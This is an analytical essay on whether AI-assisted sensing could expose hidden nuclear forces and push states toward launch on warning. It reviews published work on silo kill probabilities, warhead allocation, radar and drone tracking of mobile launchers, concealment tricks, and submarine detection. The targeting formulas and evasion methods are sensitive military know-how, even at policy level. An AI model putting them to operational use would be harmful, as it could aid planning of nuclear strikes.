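# AI, the Survival of Nuclear Forces and the Pressure to Launch on Warning

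## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat works only if some of those weapons would survive the attack. An arsenal that an enemy could destroy in one strike may even tempt the enemy to attack in a crisis. Deterrence therefore depends mainly on a state's second-strike force, the nuclear weapons it could still use after absorbing a first strike.

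In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press (2023) gives three reasons why such a force used to be fairly easy to keep. Nuclear weapons are small, so they are easy to hide. Each one does so much damage that an attacker has to destroy nearly all of them. And missile defences are imperfect, so whatever survives will probably get through. Experts disagree about how certain retaliation has to be. Some think that even a small chance of losing a city would deter almost any leader. Others want near-certainty, because deterrence also has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. According to Press, nearly all nuclear-armed governments have chosen the stricter standard for themselves.

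A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce first strike that destroys so much of an arsenal that the victim cannot retaliate or can do only as much damage as the attacker is willing to bear. Survivability is a force's ability to withstand a first strike and retaliate.

States protect their nuclear forces by hardening, concealment and redundancy, which means having many weapons of several kinds. Missiles in reinforced underground silos rely on hardening. Concealment protects mobile launchers (TELs), which are vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles, and ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), which carry long-range nuclear missiles. A state cannot build a silo in secret, and an enemy can easily destroy a mobile launcher once it has found it. Concealment has a worse flaw, which Lieber and Press (2017), in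 *The New Era of Counterforce*, call "fail deadly". If an enemy learns how to find the hidden weapons, a safe force can become vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner may not know.

The last idea is the difference between riding out an attack, launching on warning and striking first. A state that rides out an attack retaliates after the warheads explode, with whatever weapons survive. A state that launches on warning fires when its sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. A state that strikes first fires before the enemy has launched anything. Launch on warning is meant as retaliation, but it relies on sensor readings, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. If the alarm is false, the state starts a nuclear war that it would have avoided by waiting.

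### Four premises

With these terms the argument is short:

1. Better sensors, and AI to interpret what they collect, make hidden nuclear weapons findable.
2. What an attacker can find, it can destroy.
3. A state that fears this will plan to launch on warning.
4. That posture makes an accidental or mistaken nuclear war more likely.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper opposing a race to build human-level AI, sets out nearly the whole argument in a few sentences. In its account, AI helps locate submarines and missiles, which makes preventive strikes look more feasible, so nuclear powers move closer to hair-trigger alert, where they have to take "increasingly ambiguous signs" of attack seriously.

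Under the third premise, fear can lead a government to change its launch plans even if it is wrong about what its enemy's sensors can do. The danger could therefore arise even if the first two premises are false.

It is also the premise with the most room for exceptions, because a state that fears for its nuclear forces has options besides launch on warning. Launch on warning is attractive because it lets the state fire the silo-based missiles it already has before they are destroyed, but the state can also build more missiles, or more kinds of them. Press lists "alerted nuclear postures" among the likely results of vulnerability, but also holds that states can keep a robust deterrent without launching on warning if they mix hardened and mobile weapons. Press adds that a state with such a mix does not have to read every ambiguous signal in the most pessimistic way.

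The fourth premise nearly follows from the definition. Waiting for an explosion provides a check on the sensors, and launch on warning removes it. How much this raises the risk is much harder to say. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automating nuclear systems, reports that in 1983 the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. This is evidence that a nuclear power can misread its rival's behaviour, but it doesn't show how often misreadings lead to launches.

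### Hardening, in numbers

The best evidence for the second premise concerns silos, and most of it consists of calculations. Lieber and Press estimated the chance that a single American warhead would destroy a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. Between 1985 and 2017, that chance rose from 9 to 80 percent for a submarine-launched warhead and from 54 to 74 percent for one on a land-based missile.

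Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aimpoint within which half the warheads land. The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. If R is the chance that the missile and warhead work at all, the standard formula for the chance of destroying the silo is:

P = R × (1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²))

Better guidance cut the CEP of the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile, from 183 to 120 metres. With a lethal radius of about 233 metres and a reliability of 80 percent, the formula gives a 54 percent chance of destroying the target with the old guidance and 74 percent with the new, matching the article's figures.

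The formula also explains a discrepancy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a May 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the same two authors, puts the modern submarine-launched figure at about 90 percent instead of 80. The missile in question, the Trident II with its larger warhead, the W88, is so accurate that nearly every warhead that works lands inside the lethal radius. The bracket in the formula is then almost exactly 1, so P is essentially the reliability. The article treats 80 percent reliability as the traditional baseline but says that modern missiles exceed 90 percent, so the brief almost certainly used the higher value. The 80 percent figure is the right one to compare with the 9 percent of 1985, because both assume the same reliability.

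Even so, one warhead per silo is not enough for a disarming strike. If one in five warheads fails, an attack on 200 silos leaves 40 intact. The obvious remedy is to send several warheads to each silo, but for decades a problem that planners call fratricide limited this. The radiation, heat and blast of one explosion can wreck the next warhead, so the warheads have to arrive at least three to five seconds apart. But six to eight seconds after a burst near the ground, a cloud of dust forms over the target, and at re-entry speed even small particles destroy a warhead. The cloud takes about 20 minutes to settle, so there was time for only two warheads.

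Accuracy largely solves the problem of dust from one explosion interfering with the next warhead. A warhead can miss, which means exploding too far away to destroy the silo, or fail, which means never exploding near the target at all. Only a miss raises dust over an intact silo. Once misses are very rare, a silo that survives has almost always been spared by failures, which leave the air clear, so a third warhead becomes worth sending.

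In Lieber and Press's model, a Minuteman warhead in 1985 had a 46 percent chance of failing to destroy its target silo. Two warheads aimed at the same silo would both fail 21 percent of the time (0.46 × 0.46), so 42 of the 200 silos would survive. With W88 warheads at 90 percent reliability, about two silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo, and effectively none (0.2) would survive three per silo. The model also gives zero survivors with two warheads per silo if crews can spot a missile that fails during its boost phase and quickly assign its target to a reserve missile.

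Attacking 200 silos with two W88s each would take 400 warheads, and with three each would take 600, but the United States reportedly had only 384 in 2016. Destroying every silo would therefore also require the smaller W76, of which it had 768. A new fuse made this possible by sensing whether the warhead will fall short or long and adjusting the height of the explosion to compensate. Two W76s with this fuse per silo would leave one of the 200 silos intact, and Lieber and Press think that a mixture of the two warheads could destroy them all.

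Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller bombs. Lethal radius grows with the cube root of explosive yield, so halving the miss distance means an eighth of the yield can destroy the same target. Lieber and Press modelled two attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. In their model, ten W88 warheads exploding at ground level would kill millions of people across the peninsula, mostly through fallout. Twenty 0.3-kiloton bombs exploding higher up would kill about as many people as a conventional campaign, as long as the sites lay outside cities. They advise scepticism about the exact numbers because winds shift. But if the contrast is even roughly right, the expected death toll is now a weaker reason never to attempt a disarming strike.

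The model assumes that the missile is still in its silo when the warhead arrives, and this assumption matters more than the model's exact figures. Lieber and Press openly list launch on warning among the factors they left out. A state that fires in time loses only empty silos. A state with silos could safely wait when its enemies' missiles were inaccurate, but accurate missiles make waiting dangerous. Hidden weapons can still make it safe to wait, provided the enemy can't find them. Lieber and Press call finding mobile targets the biggest remaining obstacle to counterforce. As evidence that this obstacle is shrinking, they cite a model of radar satellites and drones over North Korea's roads, and the American tracking of Soviet submarines in the Cold War.

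In *Article Review 88*, Jan Ludvik (2017), a security scholar in Prague, accepts the article's argument about accuracy but doubts that being able to destroy an arsenal is enough to make a state try. Ludvik observes that it has always been doubtful whether small arsenals would survive an attack. Stronger enemies have considered destroying them, but none of those crises ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik attributes this mainly to conventional deterrence, and also to alliances, norms and geography.

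### Where AI comes in

In their 2017 article, Lieber and Press mention AI only once, in a list of improving technologies that also includes guidance systems, sensors and data processing. The closest they come elsewhere is a reference to "big data" analysis in the hunt for submarines.

In 2020 the strategist Paul Bracken made AI central to the argument in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. He expects the gain to come from combining many sources, such as drone video, hacked phones and security cameras, intercepted messages and new kinds of radar, rather than from a breakthrough in any single sensor. He argues that no human staff could direct all these sources or process what they produce, so AI has to "aim" them, pick out the targets and pass them to fast weapons. Bracken compares the result to the 1980s, when a similar build-up of American technologies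 caused paranoia and dangerous operating practices in Moscow, and warns of a "loosening of the nuclear trigger". By 2023 Press, too, was describing a specific use for AI, picking out concealed and moving targets from background noise.

This is the modest version of the AI argument, in which AI sifts sensor data faster and better than people can. It is believable because it involves only data analysis, and limited for the same reason, since software cannot find a launcher that no sensor saw. The hiding side can also use AI, and Bracken expects it to generate false images and intercepts that mislead the searchers. Press concedes that experts disagree about how well such spoofing would work. But the third premise requires only that the people who operate nuclear forces become less confident that those forces would survive, and Press argues that even the sceptics accept that this will happen.

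In the strong version of the argument, advanced AI speeds up weapons research itself until one state can defeat every part of a rival's arsenal at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) raises the possibility of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can be detected, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and perhaps an impenetrable missile defence. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI offer a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress while America's new missile submarines were still entering service. They present this as an illustration and stress how uncertain AI's effect on military science remains.

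Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the most detailed case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that the main barrier to a disarming strike has always been cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But aerospace budgets go largely to engineering, testing and paperwork. If AI did most of that work, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and the side building missiles would run out of money first.

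Pimpale is candid about what the attacker has to achieve, and lists six requirements to meet "simultaneously":

- suppress the victim's launch on warning, or outrun it;
- locate and destroy the submarines at sea, all within minutes;
- locate and destroy the mobile launchers;
- destroy every silo;
- intercept whatever survives and flies;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons at all.

The list of six requirements is the best answer to the strong version of the argument. If an attacker had an 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement, and the six were independent, its chance of meeting them all would be about 26 percent. If it failed to meet any one of them, it would probably lose its own cities.

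They are not independent. Cheap engineering would help with several at once, which is Pimpale's main point, and a good missile defence would make up for some misses elsewhere. This is a strong reply, but it relies almost entirely on missile defence, where the attacker has furthest to go. Pimpale reports in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. The scheme calls for around 100,000 in orbit.

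The requirements also conflict with each other. Pimpale's most feasible plan is a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. A rival that has watched 100,000 interceptors being launched is unlikely to leave its forces so exposed. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, but admits that espionage could reveal the deception. Pimpale also grants that preserving the ability to retaliate tends to be much easier than defending against retaliation, and that the pace of physical experiments eventually limits even an infinitely capable AI. So the objection does not depend on AI progress being slow, because the attacker would still have to build, launch and test the hardware, and could not rehearse the whole strike.

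The strong version of the argument is unconvincing as a forecast of a successful disarming strike, but it may still frighten governments. Pimpale expects those that merely believe it to shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, long before anyone has built the necessary hardware. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar point in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast. They said AI could bring arms races, riskier postures and dangerously short response times even if deterrence survives.

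### What Lieber and Press would do about it

Lieber and Press think arsenals are becoming vulnerable, but they lean against restraint. According to the summary of their article, the United States should enhance its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

They argue against cuts because a treaty that limits only nuclear weapons removes targets without limiting the conventional missiles, anti-submarine forces and cyber weapons that threaten those targets. In the Cold War, equal cuts reduced both the targets and the means of hitting them. That is no longer true once conventional weapons can destroy some of the targets. The immediate stakes are lower than they were in 2017 because New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired. *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* treats its expiry as part of a cycle in which weaker limits and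 new weapons reinforce each other.

Lieber and Press begin their case for counterforce with a war that a weak nuclear state is losing to the United States. Such a state has strong reasons to use a nuclear weapon to force a halt. Good counterforce might dissuade it, or limit the damage if it went ahead. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they caution that counterforce is no "solution" to enemy arsenals, since many countries could make their forces much more survivable given time and motivation.

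An objection follows from the four premises. If fear of a disarming strike pushes states towards launch on warning, then improving the means of such a strike adds to that fear. Lieber and Press accept much of this. They write in their article that better counterforce could tempt its owner to attack, and could cause arms racing and incentives to pre-empt among potential victims. They say that both views may be correct, and that the balance depends on the country. The policy brief adds "dangerous deployment modes" to the possible drawbacks.

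Lieber and Press come down in favor of counterforce because they believe restraint would achieve little. They argue that modern conventional war requires the same sensors and precision weapons that threaten nuclear forces, so the United States will build them anyway and rivals will react. A 2018 letter in an American Physical Society (APS) newsletter objected that calling arms racing "nearly inevitable" would take much stronger evidence than the article supplies. The inevitability argument also covers less than Lieber and Press need it to. It works for radar satellites and drones, which an air force wants whether or not its enemy has nuclear weapons. But the United States could have chosen not to add a fuse that makes hundreds of nuclear warheads effective against silos, so the argument fails there.

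## Finding mobile missiles on land

Mobile launchers, unlike silos, can move, so a disarming strike on them depends mostly on finding them. Lieber and Press divide the search into three tasks: learning the force's habits in peacetime, detecting possible launchers in wartime, and identifying the real ones. The attacker then has to hit each launcher before it drives away. Machine learning can help at every stage, but mistakes become more serious as the search goes on.

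### From garrison to target

Most countries keep their mobile launchers in hardened shelters in peacetime and plan to disperse at least some of them in a conflict. An attacker can therefore spend years studying the same garrisons, learning which roads the crews use, how they communicate and where they hide. Machine learning suits this work because images pile up faster than people can look at them, and analysts have time to check what the software flags. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an American research effort to train algorithms to spot preparations for a North Korean missile launch in satellite images and other data.

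This work could help an attacker before any launcher moves. An attacker that sees crews preparing to leave knows that the launchers are still in familiar places and soon won't be. Fetter and Sankaran worry that this would tempt a government that thought war was coming to strike first, even if it had no hope of following the launchers once they dispersed.

Once the launchers leave their bases, satellite cameras are of limited use. They need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American nuclear bases and found only 64 hours that year when a satellite could have photographed all four.

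A persistent search therefore needs radar. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives sharp images at night and through cloud. To pick out moving vehicles, operators use the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. This is hard from orbit because the satellite's own speed shifts every echo far more than a truck's does.

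This produces a moving dot. Another sensor, usually with finer resolution, has to image the dot, and a person or an image classifier has to decide whether it is a launcher.

### The North Korean case

Lieber and Press modelled how much of North Korea's road network American and allied sensors could watch. They mapped the roads digitally, calculated which stretches a satellite could see from each position, and counted how often satellites pass through the useful positions. A radar satellite up to 1,500 kilometres to the side of the peninsula can see 90 percent of the roads on average, and each satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. In the attacker's best case, the gap between passes is 24 minutes.

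The best case depends heavily on allies, because only six of its twenty military and intelligence satellites are American. The rest are German, Italian, Japanese or Israeli. The six American satellites alone, at 2.5 usable passes a day each, would make one about every 96 minutes. Lieber and Press acknowledge that the United States may lack the agreements and equipment to share such images quickly. But they left out civilian radar satellites, which have multiplied since 2017.

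Drones would cover some of the gaps. In the model, four Global Hawks (large surveillance drones) circle 80 kilometres outside North Korea and watch 54 percent of its roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country cover 84 percent, and the two groups together cover 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure combines two kinds of coverage. The outer drones watch their roads continuously, while the inner ones respond to tips. In the model, each inner drone has five minutes to fly to a point from which it can examine a suspicious vehicle up to 50 kilometres away. For the 43 percent of roads that only the inner drones cover, the tip must come from another source, such as a satellite or a hidden ground sensor. A launcher that moves between satellite passes may not trigger one. Keeping four drones in place would also take at least twelve aircraft, not counting any that North Korea shot down.

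These percentages make the evidence on radar look stronger than it is. Researchers had already used a Canadian civilian satellite, RADARSAT-2, to detect cars and trucks. But the experiment that scanned strips 150 kilometres wide, the width assumed in the model, tracked ships. One of the researchers told Lieber and Press that the method should also work for trucks.

The more basic limit is that the model measures how much road the sensors can see, not whether they can recognise a launcher on it. According to Lieber and Press, radar satellites can tell that a moving vehicle is "truck-sized". They suggest this might be enough if North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, because the United States might then attack any large vehicle near a missile garrison. A government would want a much higher standard of identification before starting a nuclear war. Lieber and Press also warn in a footnote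 against applying the results directly to Russia or China, which are larger and have bigger arsenals and more modern defences.

### Telling launchers from trucks

As an illustration, suppose an attacker is searching 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. Its detector catches 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. It would then flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real.

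A second look helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Checking the flagged vehicles with another sensor that has the same error rates would then leave about 90 launchers and only 10 false positives. But if the first sensor flagged a truck because it is shaped like a launcher, the second probably will too. Each extra check also discards some real launchers. In this example, the two checks together miss about ten, each carrying at least one nuclear weapon.

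Fetter and Sankaran give a much more discouraging estimate, in which a classifier that mislabels just 0.01 percent of other vehicles could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million ordinary vehicles per launcher, as in a search of a whole country, whereas the illustration has about a thousand. With their error rate, the illustration would produce only ten false positives in total. The number of vehicles the attacker has to search therefore matters as much as the classifier's accuracy, and good peacetime intelligence can greatly reduce that number.

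However, the attacker may not know its real error rate. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile from a slanted angle. When testers used images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its own estimate was 90 percent. This result dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved so much since then that the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of current software.

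The mismatch between training and use is harder to remove. A country can keep its best camouflage and decoys out of peacetime exercises, so its enemy can't train or test software on them. Engineers could correct the software during a long conventional war, but they would not have that chance in a disarming strike.

A defender can also try to fool the classifier. Small changes to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network mislabel it. A change that works on one network often works on others, so the defender may not need a copy of the attacker's software. Most demonstrations have used digital images, though some used physical objects such as altered stop signs. Disguising a real launcher from radar, cameras and infrared sensors at once would be considerably harder.

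### Hitting a launcher that moves

Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and a launcher can drive away in that time. The United States has chosen not to let its nuclear missiles receive new target information in flight, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. The alternative is a barrage that destroys every stretch of road the launcher could have reached.

Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, calculated the cost of a barrage against China's DF-31 missile. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, assumed a submarine close enough for its warheads to arrive in 14 minutes, or 0.23 hours. A launcher moving at v kilometres per hour is then somewhere within R = 0.23v kilometres of its last known position. China had about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, and a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within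 r = 2.875 kilometres. The number of warheads needed per launcher is therefore:

n = 0.17πR² / 2r

By this calculation, the attacker needs two warheads for a launcher moving at 20 kilometres per hour and eight for one moving at 40. Where roads are so dense that the attacker must cover the whole circle, the numbers rise to four and sixteen. Li assumed that China would have about twenty such launchers, and concluded that the United States could spare enough warheads to destroy them all if it knew where they were.

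That assumption no longer holds for China. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) lists 124 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. At eight warheads each, a barrage against all of them would take 992 warheads. The United States reportedly had 1,152 submarine warheads in 2016, and China now has 320 new silos to attack as well. American land-based missiles could supply some of the extra warheads needed, but the United States could no longer easily spare enough for a barrage. The attacker would do better to track the launchers closely and use weapons that can follow them.

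Li doubted that the United States could do the tracking. The American plan at the time was for 21 radar satellites, and Li looked for ways to shake them off:

- **Buildings and trees.** Three-storey buildings beside the road block the radar unless the satellite is high in the sky, and the radar can't pick out moving vehicles almost directly below it. That leaves about a one-in-four chance of seeing the launcher. Trees with wide crowns hide it almost completely.
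- **Turns.** A launcher moving at right angles to the satellite's line of sight produces no useful Doppler shift and can travel 200 to 560 metres unseen. If this happens at a busy junction, the operators may not know which vehicle to follow afterwards.
- **Radar stealth.** A flat-sided cover deflects radar waves away from the satellite. Reducing the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, from 10 square metres to 0.2 would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 200.

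Li thought 200 satellites would cost too much. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office put the price of each additional large radar satellite at about $1 billion, and Congress had already cancelled an early programme over its cost. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each.

Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the large ones would have covered. A hundred small ones would cost $500 million to $1 billion, so the price of scanning a given area has not fallen very much. But a hundred satellites can look from many directions and leave shorter gaps in coverage, which weakens several of Li's tricks. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

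Whoever is tracking mobile missile launchers has to follow every one on every journey, because a crew that gets away once can reach a new hiding place unobserved.

### The last launcher

An attacker can be very likely to destroy any given mobile launcher and still be likely to miss at least one. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and that the outcomes are independent. Its chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. Even 99 percent is generous, because the attacker must detect, identify and strike each launcher. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the attacker has a 97 percent chance of destroying a given launcher and about a 5 percent chance of destroying all 100.

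This calculation treats each launcher's survival as independent of the others', which is a weak assumption. The launchers share a design, a training manual and a communications network, so one breakthrough in sensing could expose all of them. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying the whole force and a 1 percent chance of destroying nothing. The expected number of survivors is still one, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 37 to 99 percent. Lieber and Press call concealment "fail deadly" because of this danger. Shared features can also ruin the attack, since a decoy that fools the classifier once may fool it everywhere. An attacker would have trouble finding out beforehand which situation it faced.

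China has relied on this kind of doubt for decades. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang of Renmin University modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured", and inferred that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls the underlying idea "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the enemy must never be confident of a completely successful disarming strike. By that standard, a 37 percent chance of total success might well be low enough, since it leaves a 63 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. But Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, and better sensors could reduce it.

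### Iraq and Iran

Real hunts for mobile missiles have involved conventional weapons, and claims of launchers destroyed have been unreliable. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force, later found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. Many of the targets were probably decoys, or trucks that looked like launchers. The coalition controlled the air throughout, so the difficulty was finding and recognising the launchers.

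Israel appears to have done much better against Iran in June 2025. Its military said that it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in the twelve-day war, but this is a combatant's claim, and Iran was still firing missiles on the morning of the ceasefire. Israel had gained control of the air over western Iran within days, so its drones could search for launchers and its aircraft could strike them within minutes. An attacker would not have that control at the start of a war with China. Destroying half the launchers is a major success against conventional missiles because fewer missiles arrive, but it would be nowhere near enough for a disarming strike.

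### Can the hiders keep up?

A country can hide a missile launcher by making it look ordinary. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common semi-truck. Hundreds of thousands of such trucks were on Soviet highways, so even the sharpest satellite image would not have distinguished the launcher from them. Radio signals could reveal a launcher's location, but Fetter and Sankaran think a country could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to make the false messages convincing.

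Lieber and Press expect the hunters to stay ahead anyway, partly because they are usually richer than the countries they hunt. They also point out that many countermeasures have drawbacks. Radio silence protects a crew from eavesdroppers but makes it easier to cut the crew off from its commanders. Avoiding coastal roads hides launchers from drones offshore but confines them to a smaller area. Extra guards or air defences may show the enemy where to look. The hider also has to defeat every sensor at once, because jamming radar satellites does not stop cameras, drones or tracking devices.

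The argument from wealth works for North Korea but much less well for China, which can afford more launchers, good air defences and weapons that attack satellites. The argument about multiple sensors is stronger, but it leaves out how much the hunter depends on correctly identifying what the sensors find. A truck that looks exactly like a launcher creates the same problem whether a satellite, a drone or a ground sensor found it. Lieber and Press accept that mobile forces can stay secure if their owner can keep drones out and blind the satellites.

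Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable country should be able to use camouflage, concealment and deception to defeat persistent tracking. They are less sure that its government would trust these methods without also building more nuclear weapons. In 2007, when China could still move its missiles without their warheads, Li warned that Chinese leaders might feel forced to consider putting the warheads on board if they came to believe American claims of persistent tracking.

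## Finding submarines at sea

Radar and light, the main tools for searching for missile launchers, do not travel far through seawater. Sound does, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. A nuclear submarine always makes some noise, chiefly from its propeller and the machinery that turns reactor heat into motion. Passive sonar picks up this noise with underwater microphones, called hydrophones, and sends out no signal that would reveal the listener.

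### How passive sonar works

Engineers work out whether a sensor will hear a submarine with the passive sonar equation:

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

- SL, the source level, is how loud the submarine is.
- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound fades on its way to the sensor.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise from waves, ships and animals.
- AG, the array gain, is the benefit of combining many hydrophones, which can favour sound from one direction over noise from all the others.
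- DT, the detection threshold, is how far the signal has to stand out from the remaining noise before the operator or the software reports a submarine. Better processing lowers it.

The sensor will probably detect the submarine if SE, the signal excess, is above zero. All the terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 3 decibels doubles the power and adding 10 multiplies it by ten. In deep open water, sound spreads roughly as a sphere, and the loss at a distance of r metres is 20 × log₁₀(r). An improvement of G decibels anywhere in the equation therefore multiplies the detection range by 10^(G/20).

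Suppose a navy wants to cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean with sensors that can each hear a submarine 20 kilometres away. Each sensor covers about 1,257 square kilometres, so the navy needs about 8,000 of them, ignoring overlaps. If better processing gains 3 decibels, the range grows by a factor of 1.4, to 28 kilometres. This doubles the area each sensor covers, so the navy needs only about 4,000. But if the other side then makes its submarines 3 decibels quieter, the navy needs about 8,000 again.

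Conditions in the real sea vary by much more than 3 decibels. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Tom Stefanick, 2025) reports that background noise in the deep centre of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. East of the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Stefanick also cites a Chinese study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, which estimated that a large American seabed array would detect a slow submarine from between 5 and 63 kilometres away. An array towed behind a ship would detect it from 1 to 6 kilometres. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming oceans will change how sound travels underwater.

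A sonar system searching a large area decides thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine, and nearly all the sounds are not. Lowering the detection threshold catches fainter submarines but produces more false positives, and if there are too many of them the software can no longer follow a real submarine, however much computing power it has. Longer arrays and longer listening times help, but sound loses its regular pattern as it crosses the ocean, which limits both. Stefanick thinks passive detection ranges are shrinking despite better processing. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

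### The Cold War record

Lieber and Press base their case on parts of the Cold War when the United States trailed Soviet missile submarines at sea. The Soviet Union needed a decade or more to respond. American attack submarines were much quieter than their targets, and a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS made the oceans "relatively" transparent, as Defense One (2020) puts it. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet missile submarines were. An American submarine followed each one at sea, and Jeremiah was confident of being able to do "something quite serious" to the force at very short notice.

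Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that this history gives no "technically valid basis" for judging American submarines vulnerable. In their view, Lieber and Press assume that better sensors and data processing will help the hunters again. A proper assessment would start with the greatest distance at which anyone could hear an American missile submarine, which Lieber and Press never estimate.

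The exact noise level is secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas cite a 1980s estimate of 90 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, America's current missile submarine. If sound spreads spherically, a submarine that is 20 decibels quieter can be detected from only a tenth of the distance, so finding it takes 100 times as many sensors. A navy that needed 8,000 sensors to find a 110-decibel submarine would need 800,000 to find a 90-decibel one.

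Snyder and Pelopidas are right about American submarines. The United States could trail Soviet submarines because they were loud. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China, and that either country is even less likely to gain one over the United States. But the Soviet Union's slow response bears out Lieber and Press's warning that concealment can "fail deadly".

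### What new technology adds

The most thorough recent assessment is by Eli Sanchez, who studied the question at MIT. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines: quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustic sensors and AI. An earlier summary of Sanchez's research also lists lidar, which uses laser pulses to detect objects. Sanchez makes order-of-magnitude estimates of what each technology could do. These estimates are too rough to decide close cases, but they can rule out a technology that falls short by a factor of a hundred.

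Sanchez finds that quantum sensors don't address the problems that currently limit detection. Some of these sensors measure magnetic fields, which a submarine's steel hull distorts. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about one kilometre and mentions claims of six for quantum sensors. Because the distortion fades with the cube of the distance, a sensor six kilometres away has to pick up a signal 216 times weaker than at one kilometre. Decoys could easily fool a sensor that sensitive, and a six-kilometre range would still cover little of an ocean.

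Sanchez judges that advanced acoustic sensors do no better. The sonar equation suggests this is because, once a hydrophone can detect the sea's background noise, making it more sensitive amplifies that noise as much as the submarine's sound.

Satellites and lidar would need advances far beyond what Sanchez considers plausible in the foreseeable future. By Stefanick's figures, a satellite in low orbit passes over a hull ten metres wide in about a thousandth of a second, so it would have to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second to hit the hull three times. That would take a two-kilowatt laser, and clouds would still block the light. Radar works through cloud and can sometimes detect the traces that a submarine's wake leaves on the surface, but the chance of this drops sharply when the submarine is slow and deep, which is how missile submarines patrol.

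Sanchez finds that AI applied to passive sonar is the only technology that can improve detection. Navies already use it. Breaking Defense (2024) describes algorithms that combine acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors. Sanchez calls the gains evolutionary rather than revolutionary, and thinks it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

The judgement about AI is the most open to doubt. Sanchez relies on algorithms in the unclassified literature, and navies may have better ones. AI is also improving so fast that its performance up to 2026 is weak evidence of how it will perform in the 2040s. OpenAI raises the possibility of such rapid progress in a thought experiment about faster research on undersea sensing.

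But software can use only the information that reaches the hydrophones. Stefanick notes that published neural networks still do worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and that the most successful ones are combined with models of ocean physics. Faster research would also help engineers make submarines quieter, and generative AI could produce more convincing decoys.

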